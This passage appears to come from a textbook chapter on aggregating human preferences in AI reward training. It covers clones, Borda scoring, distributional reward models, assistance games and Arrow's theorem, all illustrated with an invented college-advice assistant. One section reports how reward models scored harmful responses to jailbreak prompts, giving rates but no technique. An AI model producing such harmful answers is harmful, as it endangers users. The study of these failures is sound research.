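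Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores learned in standard reward training. Language models routinely produce clones because their samples tend to cluster around a few typical answers. The model that writes the candidates therefore has some influence over the result. If it mostly writes secular answers, as the models in the five-country study did, every other answer is compared mostly with secular ones.

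Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight w is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, and the loss multiplies each comparison of a with b by w(a) × w(b). In their illustration, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added beside it, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the college example, the four wordings of A would share roughly the weight that one wording had alone, and B would win again.

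Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted version of training is robust to clones, and they tested it on neural reward models for a single request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding clones to the data changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted version, the scores barely changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur in a trained reward model, but the annotators were simulated, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common it is in practice.

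The weights also depend on what counts as similar. Halpern and colleagues note that the correction removes the need to find duplicates but requires choosing a measure of distance. That choice can matter to people with little influence elsewhere. For example, a page of campus advice may be very close to the same page with one added sentence about the Pell Grant, but a student who can't afford college wouldn't consider them duplicates.

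### Ranking a pair against everyone's wishes

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score when training can set each response's score independently, because it also has the higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can fail when the scores have to come from a limited formula.

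They study linear reward models, which score each response as a weighted sum of its features. Training can change only the weights. A small version of their counterexample, with numbers chosen for the college assistant, uses two features: the amount of campus-life content in a response and its friendliness, both measured relative to C. Better-off customers put a weight of 1 on campus-life content and 3 on friendliness. Low-income customers put a weight of −1 on campus-life content and 0 on friendliness. The company adds C2, a revision of C with very slightly less campus-life content and a very slightly friendlier tone.

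| Response | Campus content | Friendliness | Appeal to 45 better-off customers | Appeal to 30 low-income customers | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All 75 customers prefer C2 to C, but the model that best fits their choices scores C2 lower. Its weights are about 0.19 for campus content and 0.13 for friendliness. To rank C2 above C, it would need to weight friendliness more than twice as heavily as campus content. B's lead over C would then be more than three times A's lead over B, which fits badly with a population that splits 60/40 on both pairs. Ranking C2 and C correctly hardly lowers the loss, because they are so alike that any moderate weights give them nearly equal scores.

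Ge and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry loss to every loss in a broad family that includes the ones developers normally use. Reducing the labels to majority votes doesn't solve it, because any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority also fails in some cases. They construct a method that always respects unanimous preferences by ruling out every ranking that contradicts one. It then places the responses with the most majority wins as high as a linear model can.

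Using a more flexible reward model does not guarantee that this failure goes away. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that it remains possible for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. But the counterexamples get more elaborate as the model becomes more flexible. For a polynomial of degree 10, the paper's counterexample needs 112 responses in carefully chosen positions. The result therefore gives little indication of how often a large reward model would make this mistake.

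Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more relevant to constitutional methods, where the "voters" are a few written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear models satisfy unanimity if the compared pairs differ by equal amounts and in evenly spread directions. Real data are far from meeting these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to compare.

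A little evidence comes from real data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning linear rewards. In tests on synthetic and real preferences, it produced fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the linear Bradley–Terry model. Linear models are much simpler than the reward models companies train, so this doesn't show that a commercial chatbot has the problem.

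Another problem for more detailed reward models is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank A, B, C, another third rank B, C, A, and the rest rank C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, and the best fit gives every response the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that only a model detailed enough to tell all three responses apart has to fit the whole cycle. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at a middle level of detail. A more detailed model could in principle ignore the extra detail, so its higher error probably comes from imperfect training.

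### People with the strongest preferences

A person can't prefer something more than 100% of the time, so once she is certain, her comparisons no longer reflect how much she cares. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out what this does to the fitted reward. They assume that each person i has her own list of feature weights, v(i), that she chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and that the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. Then:

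fitted weights are proportional to the average over people of w(i) × v(i)

w(i) = the average over comparisons of p(i) × (1 − p(i))

Here p(i) is the probability that person i picks the first response. The multiplier p(i) × (1 − p(i)) is 0.25 if she chooses at random, 0.09 if she is 90% sure, and about 0.01 if she is 99% sure. So the people who are most certain get the smallest multipliers, whereas a true average of people's preferences would give everyone the same one.

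A person's influence on the fitted weights levels off as they care more. Suppose the gap in utility between two responses is typically about 1 for Ana and about 10 for Ben. Ben cares ten times as much, but his influence is less than twice hers. Aouad and colleagues say that in the limit, the people who care most are ignored, which seems too strong under their own assumptions, because v(i) grows as w(i) shrinks.

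Even so, levelling off can give the higher score to an option that is worse on average. Suppose 70% of a population gain 1 unit of utility from an option and 30% lose 10, for an average loss of 2.3. The 70% choose the option 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so it wins about 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Its score would be practically the same if the 30% lost 1,000 units each.

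Their correction, the sign estimator, changes the loss. It chooses scores to make this as large as possible:

average of y × sign(r(a) − r(b))

where y is 1 if the person picked a and −1 if she picked b, and the sign is 1 or −1 depending on which score is higher. This just counts how often the scores put a pair in the order that the person chose. The size of the gap no longer matters, so the scores don't have to reproduce anybody's choice probabilities. Since the count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, Aouad and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth curve that gets steeper as training goes on.

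The sign estimator provably recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric. Roughly, for each person who likes a response more than average, someone else must like it less than average by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so following the majority on every pair recovers that order.

But symmetry is missing when a small group has a lot at stake. In the example with the 70% and the 30%, the option still wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also chooses it. For the college assistant, it ranks A first because 60% of customers prefer it, although the other 40% have more at stake. The sign estimator corrects a bias in how training averages people, but it can't supply the missing information about how much they care.

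The method did better than standard training in a simulation that did not impose symmetry. Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people based on their answers to about 500 questions, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate each twin's preferences over 43,834 pairs of responses. The angle between the learned weights and the twins' true average weights fell from 63° with standard training to 41°. The share of pairs that the learned scores ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% or 13% to about 8%. This is encouraging, but the "true" preferences were a language model's guesses, and the simulation didn't train a chatbot with either set of scores.

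### When the Borda count is a good rule

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A response does well if most people rank it near the top, and badly if some love it and others hate it. This is sensible for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones, and some chatbot users would probably agree.

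Giving less influence to people with extreme preferences can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who otherwise criticize standard training, warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. A fanatic, for example, may care more than anyone else about what a chatbot says about his enemies. Giving full weight to how strongly people feel would also reward them for exaggerating.

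The choice of aggregation rule hardly matters when annotators mostly agree. If everyone ranks the responses in the same order, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and average utility all produce that order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order still matches average utility when people's differences from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution. This fairly describes careless mistakes, and perhaps small differences in taste. InstructGPT's contractors mostly agreed with each other, which probably explains much of its success.

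Another defence of standard training is a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, cited by Dong and colleagues, that it follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison, as often happens in practice. But if "majority" here means the majority of the people who labelled a pair, it is just one person's choice, which is little evidence of what most of the population wants.

The Borda count also does not always choose a compromise. It chose the mixed advice in the variation where low-income customers liked that advice best. In the original example, the two groups rank the options in exactly opposite orders. When that happens, the larger group's favourite always wins and the compromise comes second. Including data from the 25 non-users would have made the low-income group the larger one. The Borda scores would then have been 0.45 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C, and the same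 training at strength 10 would have given C about 75% of the time and A about 5%.

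## Separating disagreement from uncertainty, and acting on what remains unknown

Suppose 60% of the labels in the college company's data favour campus advice (A) over financial-aid information (C). Every customer might be undecided and pick A six times in ten, or 60% of customers might always pick A while the other 40% never do, as in the example. Standard training gives the same scores in both cases. The company would still want to know which is true, because undecided customers may need more information, while customers who disagree with each other need different answers.

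### Asking the same person twice

The simplest way to find out is to ask each customer the same question twice. If an undecided customer answers independently each time, her two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A customer who has made up her mind gives the same answer both times. Across 75 customers, the company would expect about 39 matching pairs if everyone is undecided and 75 if nobody is, so even a small survey would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

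Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If p is a person's own chance of picking A, then:

match rate = 0.52 + 2 × (variance of p across people)

The variance is 0 when everyone has p = 0.6, and 0.24 when 60% of people have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. A match rate of 76% is halfway between the rates in these two cases. The company would see it if half its customers were undecided, each with p = 0.6, and the other half were firmly split 60 to 40.

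The figure of 0.52 applies only when 60% of labels favour A. In the kidney study, participants gave the same answer to a repeated case between 80% and 94% of the time, but these rates alone don't show that they had firm views. If 95% of all answers to a case favour one patient, people with no firm view who each pick that patient 95% of the time would repeat their answer 90.5% of the time.

Repeated answers are also rarely independent, because people who remember their first answer may stick to it. A firm answer shows that a choice is stable, but not what the person wants, since two people who want the same thing may choose differently if they disagree about the facts.

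### Four kinds of unknown

A developer may not know whether a person doubts her own preference or whether people disagree with each other. The developer may also have too little data and be unsure which moral standard or aggregation rule is right.

| What is unknown | Unacknowledged | Acknowledged | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person prefers, when she is unsure herself | A forced choice enters the data as a preference | The data include ties, "not sure" answers and repeats | Information and time to think |
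| Which of several conflicting preferences a user has | Training treats the minority's answers as noise | The reward model outputs a spread of utilities | Learning who the user is |
| What more data would show | An unfamiliar response gets one confident score | The score has an error margin | More comparisons |
| Which moral standard or rule is right | The training loss settles it without anyone noticing | The developer states the rule and tries others | Moral argument |

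Suppose a sixteen-year-old has never thought about how she would pay for college. She picks campus advice because the form requires a choice, and the log records that as a preference. If the form had a "not sure" button, the company would learn that she needs more information before her choice means much.

Thin data are a different problem. If the company has asked only ten customers and six picked A, true support for A could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 7,500 customers and the same share, the range would be about 59% to 61%. The extra data would make the company surer that 40% disagree, but they wouldn't make anyone agree. For a response unlike anything in the data, the company could train several reward models on different random parts of the data and see how far their scores differ. (None of this covers people who are missing from the data altogether, for whom the company can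 only calculate bounds.)

Even if the company knew every fact about the students, it would still be uncertain which rule to follow. Among the 75 customers, the Borda count picks A, maximizing average utility picks financial-aid information (C), and maximizing the utility of whichever group does worse picks the mixed advice (B).

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, report that annotators disagreed on 39% of about 10,000 response pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Common causes were length, formatting, taste, refusals on safety grounds and prompts that left unclear what the user wanted. Vague prompts and differences in taste probably call for different remedies, but both appear in the data as disagreement.

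### What richer answers can identify

A developer who wants to know how much people differ has to record which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably recover the variance of people's preferences without information about the annotators.

We can see what different questions would reveal by comparing the college company's customers with two other invented groups of 75. In the scattered group, 25 people rank the options A, B, C, and ten people hold each of the other five possible rankings. Members of the undecided group have no fixed ranking. They answer each question afresh, with the same odds of giving each answer as a randomly drawn member of the scattered group.

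| Question | Divided (the company's customers) | Scattered | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison: prefer A to B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two comparisons: prefer A to B and also B to C | 60% | 33% | 36% |
| Best of three: pick A, B, C | 60%, 0%, 40% | 47%, 27%, 27% | 47%, 27%, 27% |
| Same comparison twice: answers match | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The three groups give the same result on every comparison of two options, including A against C and B against C. Asking for a favourite among all three options shows that the company's customers are divided into two camps, because none of them picks B. But telling scattered views from indecision requires asking people the same question again.

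The comparison with a scattered group adapts an example from Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues' *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026). They prove that several common measures of disagreement, such as the variance of an option's rank, require people's first choices from sets of three. No fixed set size is always enough, because two populations can make the same first choices from every set of up to k options but differ on sets of k + 1. But comparing pairs is enough if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. If the company knew that nobody ranks the compromise last, it could work out everyone's first choices from pairs alone.

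*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how few questions a developer needs to ask each person. In its model, a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and people differ in their weights. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to determine how widely utilities vary. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights, as is one graded comparison, where a person answers only if her preference is strong.

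These strong results depend on demanding assumptions. The developer must be able to create a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Everyone's weights must also have the same overall size, so nobody cares more than anyone else in total. Without a similar assumption, one comparison per person isn't even enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, drop the assumption about weights and let each person compare the same pair several times. They assume that people choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so someone who cares little will sometimes switch. One of their methods scores a person who picks A on W occasions out of d as follows:

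estimated gap = H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

For someone who picks A 60% of the time, the true gap is 0.41, and five repeats give an average estimate of 0.39. For someone who picks A 99% of the time, the true gap is 4.6, but five repeats give an average estimate of only 2.2. The estimates are therefore least accurate for the people who care most. Aiyer and Shao limit this error by assuming that utilities lie in a fixed range. The number of repeats needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. Platforms may not collect even that many repeats. An early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all subjects.

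Response times could reveal the strength of a preference without extra questions. Psychologists have found that people decide faster when they care more. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), shoppers who strongly want to skip a product tend to do so quickly. The usual model treats a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better option and stops at +½ or −½. The drift rate, v, is the gap in utility between the options. The average end point equals v times the average decision time, so dividing the average end point by the average time gives v.

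If every customer leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time, the average end point is 0.1, the gap v is 0.41, and a decision takes about 0.25 units of time. If 60% of customers have a gap of 10 in favour of A and 40% have a gap of 10 against it, the average end point is still 0.1, but decisions take only 0.05 units. Quick answers with a 60/40 split would therefore suggest that customers are divided. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only choices can't always adapt to people whose preferences are new to it, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to learn from fewer comparisons. An annotator comparing two long answers probably spends most of her time reading, so response times may be less informative there than for simple choices.

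Letting people say that two responses are equally good removes another ambiguity. The 45 choices of A could come from 15 customers who prefer it and 60 who have no preference and split evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how far data from forced choices can separate such indifference from lasting differences between people. Developers have had a practical reason to leave ties out, since the standard loss for direct preference optimisation can't use them (*TODO*, 2024). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with one that includes a tie as a third outcome.

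Someone who presses a tie button may find two options equally good, or may be unable to rank them because they offer such different things. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes a test that philosophers use to tell these cases apart. Suppose a student can't choose between a college near her family and a better one far away, and the distant college then offers her another $100. If she had considered the two equally good, she should now prefer the distant one, so if she still can't choose, they weren't equal. Wang argues that current AI agents can't make this distinction because they look for an optimal option, which presupposes that each option is better than, worse than or equal to every other. The test could help a company decide when to stop collecting comparisons, because asking the student again won't produce a preference she doesn't have.

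### Reward models that output a spread

Most existing datasets lack these richer answers, so Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for signs of hidden context in ordinary comparisons. Hidden context includes who made a judgement, what instructions the annotator received, the day of the week and the annotator's carelessness.

Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and a neural network outputs both. The chance that a beats b is then:

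P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as the standard method does. The other version divides the utility scale into evenly spaced levels and learns a probability for each.

This can't work with only two responses, because a small gap with a small spread predicts the same 60% as a large gap with a large spread. It requires comparing a response with many others. If half the public loves a response and half hates it, it will win about half its comparisons whether its rival is poor or excellent. A wide spread predicts this pattern, which no single score can do. In the simulation where opinion was divided only about options of 0.8 or more, DPL gave wide spreads only to those options.

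Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context across a dataset with a number between 0 and 1:

r² = variance of the means across responses / (that variance + average variance within a response)

A low r² means the text of responses explains little of the variation in how people value them. Calculated from the 75 college customers' true utilities, r² would be 0.06, so their incomes, which are not in the log, account for the other 94% of the variation.

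Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their main test on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward models had no information about which criterion applied. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful response. The cautious versions of DPL judged each response by the bottom 1% of its spread of scores instead of the mean.

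| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

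DPL detected the conflict. In its normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. Detecting the conflict didn't make the model safer by itself. When they used the mean, both versions of DPL preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did, and the improvement came from using the spread. The researchers tested only which responses the reward models preferred, so this is indirect evidence about how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

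The spread doesn't show where the hidden context comes from. A response gets the same wide spread whether each annotator is wavering or half of them love it and half hate it. DPL also treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both. With just the three college responses, the normal version could match the 60% shares only by putting almost all of the spread on A or almost all of it on C, although customers are divided about both. Comparing many more responses probably makes such errors smaller.

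Newer methods also blur the kinds of uncertainty. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. It reportedly beats earlier reward models by 2.9% to 7.4% on standard benchmarks. The paper interprets a wide distribution as low confidence and notes that several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators, so the same distribution has to represent both. The benchmarks test whether a model picks the better response, so they are weak evidence about whether the spread of its predicted ratings matches how much people disagree.

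Pan and colleagues convert graded answers into low, middle and high values: 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for "A is clearly better", and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for a tie. They combine annotators' values into one number, which training uses as the target probability that A wins. If one annotator says that A is clearly better, another says the same of B, and the two count equally, the average is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the combined number does not distinguish their disagreement from a tie. When annotators disagree, Pan and colleagues also treat a prediction of 0.5 as ideal. This is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but a developer who knows that 60% prefer A would do better to predict 60%.

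### Choosing cautiously, or asking first

A system that represents its uncertainty can take it into account when choosing what to do. Suppose the college assistant has the two groups' utilities and the share of customers who are better-off (60%), but not the current user's group.

| | A: campus advice | B: mixed advice | C: financial-aid information | Ask, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off customers (60%) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
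| Low-income customers (40%) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.49 | **0.54** | **0.72** |
| Worse-served group | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.30 | **0.60** |

If the assistant can't ask, giving C yields the highest average utility. An assistant that is cautious about the worse-served group gives B, which lowers the average by 0.05 but raises the lowest group's utility from 0.30 to 0.40. Ge and colleagues (2026) suggest a milder form of caution, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Under this rule, B scores highest when the multiple is above about 0.23.

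Asking which group the user belongs to does much better. The assistant can then give A to better-off customers and C to low-income ones, for an average of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72. This is 0.18 per conversation more than the best average without the question. If 95% of customers were better-off, the assistant could already guess well, and asking would add only 0.04.

The calculation assumes that customers answer truthfully. If a share e of each group gives the wrong answer and the assistant believes everyone, the average is 0.72 − 0.5e, which is better than not asking as long as fewer than 36% are wrong. The assistant could do better by allowing for errors. Once more than 20% of answers are wrong, it should give B to people who say they are better-off, because too many of those people are low-income students for whom A is nearly useless.

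### Why an uncertain machine gains by deferring

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general proposal for AI safety. In 2016 they introduced the assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without being given the utility function. The person's choices, instructions and objections are therefore evidence about the machine's goal.

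Suppose the assistant normally gives campus advice and is considering a switch to financial-aid information. Let U be the change in the user's utility. It is −0.3 for a better-off customer and +0.8 for a low-income one. The assistant has three choices:

1. It can keep to A, which changes nothing and so is worth 0.
2. It can switch without asking. The expected gain is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.14.
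3. It can propose the switch and let the user refuse. Better-off customers refuse and get 0, and low-income customers accept and gain 0.8, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Adding 0.32 to A's average of 0.40 gives 0.72, the same figure as before. In general, the average of max(U, 0) is never less than max(average of U, 0). So if the person knows what is good for her, letting her decide can't make the expected result worse, and it makes the result better whenever the machine's estimate allows for both a gain and a loss. This is also a reason for a machine to let people switch it off, because someone who reaches for the switch probably has information that the machine lacks.

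If the assistant were certain that the user was better-off, it would expect to gain nothing from her answer and would have no reason to ask. The reason to ask also weakens when people make mistakes. With the numbers above, deferring to a user who is wrong more than 36% of the time is worse than switching without asking.

### When the true preference is not on the list

The argument also assumes that the person's real preferences are among those the machine considers possible. Suppose the assistant considers only the two types of customer in the table and assumes that people answer its questions correctly 90% of the time. A student without legal immigration status tells it twice that she is worried about money. The odds that she is the low-income type rise from 40:60 to 54:1, a probability of 98%. By the assistant's calculation, one more answer couldn't change its choice, so it stops asking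 and gives her C. But C is mostly about the Pell Grant, which she can't legally receive.

When she says this is no use to her, the assistant counts her reply as one of the 10% of mistaken answers. The odds fall to 6:1, and C still has the highest expected utility. A good language model would probably interpret her reply correctly. The problem is more serious when a person's reaction is harder to interpret, or when the machine's designers never thought of the preference. More data may not help, because the probabilities concentrate on whichever listed possibility fits best, even if it fits badly. The machine can then assign a very high probability to a preference that nobody has.

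A designer can reserve some probability for "none of these" and have the system stop when a person's answers fit every listed type badly. This makes the failure less likely, but the designer still has to decide how much probability to reserve and what the system should do when it stops. It is also prudent to let people stop the system regardless of what it calculates about their reasons.

### Doubt about the moral standard

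Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers can't escape moral uncertainty by asking people what they want and adding up the answers. The moral questions remain but are harder to see, because someone still has to decide who has standing, how to measure their views and which procedure should combine them. In one of their examples, a moderation system has to decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack, weighing the protection of children against the picture's historical value. A poll of users would give an answer, but whoever ran it would have to decide whether the views of the woman photographed as a child, who is still alive, should count for more than those of a passing reader.

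Some philosophers suggest treating moral theories like other uncertain claims. The company would weight each rule by how likely it is to be right and choose the response with the highest weighted score. With half the weight on average utility and half on the worse-served group, A scores 0.25, B 0.445 and C 0.42. B wins whenever the worse-served group gets more than a third of the weight.

This works neatly because both rules use the same utility scale. The Borda count instead measures how often people prefer a response, and there is no obvious way to convert that into utility. Someone who believes that students have a right to hear about aid would also object to trading that right against other people's convenience. And adding up weighted scores is itself a moral choice that people can dispute.

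The company can sometimes avoid the dispute by having the assistant ask first. Each student then gets the response she likes best, which satisfies all three rules. This works because the advice mainly affects the person who reads it. If a scholarship had only ten places, telling more students about it would lower the chances of those who already knew, and the company would have to settle the dispute after all.

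### What hedging costs

Cautious answers can be bland. Nobody in the example likes the mixed advice best, and an assistant that always avoids upsetting anyone will give a lot of mixed advice. Extreme caution also lets a very small group veto a response. If one of 75 customers got no utility from B, judging each response by its bottom 1%, as in the jailbreak tests, would give B a score of 0, and the assistant would switch to C.

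Hedged wording may not express real uncertainty. Kejriwal (2026), in *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, points out that people hear "probably" as a report of what the speaker believes, whereas a model trained on human feedback has learned which wording earns approval. A student who reads that she "may be eligible" for a grant can't tell whether the assistant weighed her circumstances or hedged because annotators liked cautious answers. Unless the wording is linked to a probability that someone has checked, it doesn't help her decide whether to apply.

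Some decisions can't wait for someone to answer a question. A self-driving car has to choose its path many times a minute, and Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many such settings. The company's assistant has time to ask, but too many questions would cancel the gain from asking. If each question lowers the user's benefit by 0.02 because it takes time and annoys her, one question that reveals her group leaves a net gain of 0.16, while nine questions would use up the whole 0.18. The assistant also can't question the 25 students who get its advice second-hand, although it could ask their counsellors whom the advice is for.

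Questions may also burden some people more than others. A question about family income is easy for a better-off student to answer but may embarrass a poor one, who could skip it or lie. Asking whether she wants to hear about ways to pay for college would be kinder, but a student who has already decided she could never afford it may say no.

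## Choosing a rule for combining conflicting preferences

If the college assistant can identify which kind of student is asking, it can give her the answer she likes best. If it can't, or if one answer has to serve everyone, the company needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or policy. Standard reward training uses the Borda count by default. The company could choose another rule, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based on rankings has every property we might want.

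### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return one collective ranking. He set four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the collective ranking is always complete and consistent. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
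- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, then A ranks above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always become the collective ranking, whatever everyone else wants.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all four conditions. The proof shows that any rule meeting the first three has a dictator. A set of people is decisive if, whenever they all prefer one option to another, the rule ranks it higher, whatever everyone else thinks.

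1. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive.
2. Suppose some set of people gets its way on A over B when everyone else disagrees. Let its members rank the options A, B, C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. Then A ranks above B, and B ranks above C by unanimity, so A ranks above C. The outsiders could have ordered A and C either way, so by independence the set always gets its way on A over C. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes the set decisive.
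3. Split a decisive set into two parts, X and Y. Let X rank the options A, B, C, let Y rank them B, C, A, and let everyone else rank them C, A, B. X and Y both prefer B to C, so B ranks above C. If B also ranks above A, then Y has got its way alone. If not, A ranks at least as high as B and therefore above C, which only X wanted. By step 2, either X or Y is decisive.
4. Repeat the split until one person is left. She is a dictator.

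Each practical rule violates at least one condition. The Borda count violates independence. In the original example, campus advice (A) has a higher Borda score than mixed advice (B). If low-income customers move B above financial-aid information (C), changing their ranking from C, B, A to B, C, A, then B scores higher than A, even though no customer has changed her preference between A and B.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, another chapter of the textbook on preference learning, describes a weaker condition that the Borda count meets. Under this condition, the order of two options in the combined ranking may also depend on how many other options each person places between them. This seems reasonable because someone who ranks C between B and A may care more about the difference between B and A than someone who ranks them next to each other. But a language model wrote the options, and a different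 set would have put different options in between.

Deciding each pair by majority vote keeps independence and unanimity, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Cycles can't occur if preferences are single-peaked, so a company that is sure they are can give up the unrestricted domain instead. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons, while the Copeland rule counts each option's majority wins. Both rules choose an option that beats all the others whenever there is one, but both violate independence (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026, *Differential Voting*). Reward scores can't represent a cycle, so any method that trains a reward model has to violate some other condition.

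Some rules avoid the theorem by producing a different kind of output or using a different kind of input. Maximal lotteries return a probability for each option instead of a ranking. Average utility, Nash welfare and maximin use people's utilities, which contain more information than rankings.

### What each rule chooses for the 75 customers

A maximal lottery is a mixture of options that no other option beats on average. If one option wins every majority contest, the lottery gives it 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the lottery gives each a third. Among the customers, A beats both B and C by 45 votes to 30, so majority rule and maximal lotteries both choose A.

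As before, C has the highest average utility (0.54, against 0.49 for B and 0.40 for A). Nash welfare multiplies everyone's utilities together instead of adding them. Doubling one person's utility then makes up for halving another's, so only a large gain for someone comfortable can justify a small loss for someone with very little. Taking the geometric mean puts the product back on the scale of a single person's utility. B narrowly wins under this rule, with a geometric mean of 0.48, against 0.47 for C and 0.29 for A.

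Maximin looks only at the group that does worst, so with a single response it chooses B, as the cautious assistant did. If the assistant can vary its answers, maximin gives B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time:

better-off customers: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.50

low-income customers: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50

(Nash welfare also does better with a mixture, 60% B and 40% C, which gives the groups 0.45 and 0.60.)

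| Rule | 75 customers | All 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | C |
| Majority rule and maximal lotteries | A | C |
| Average utility | C | C |
| Nash welfare, one response | B | C |
| Maximin, one response | B | B |
| Maximin, mixture | 80% B, 20% C | 80% B, 20% C |

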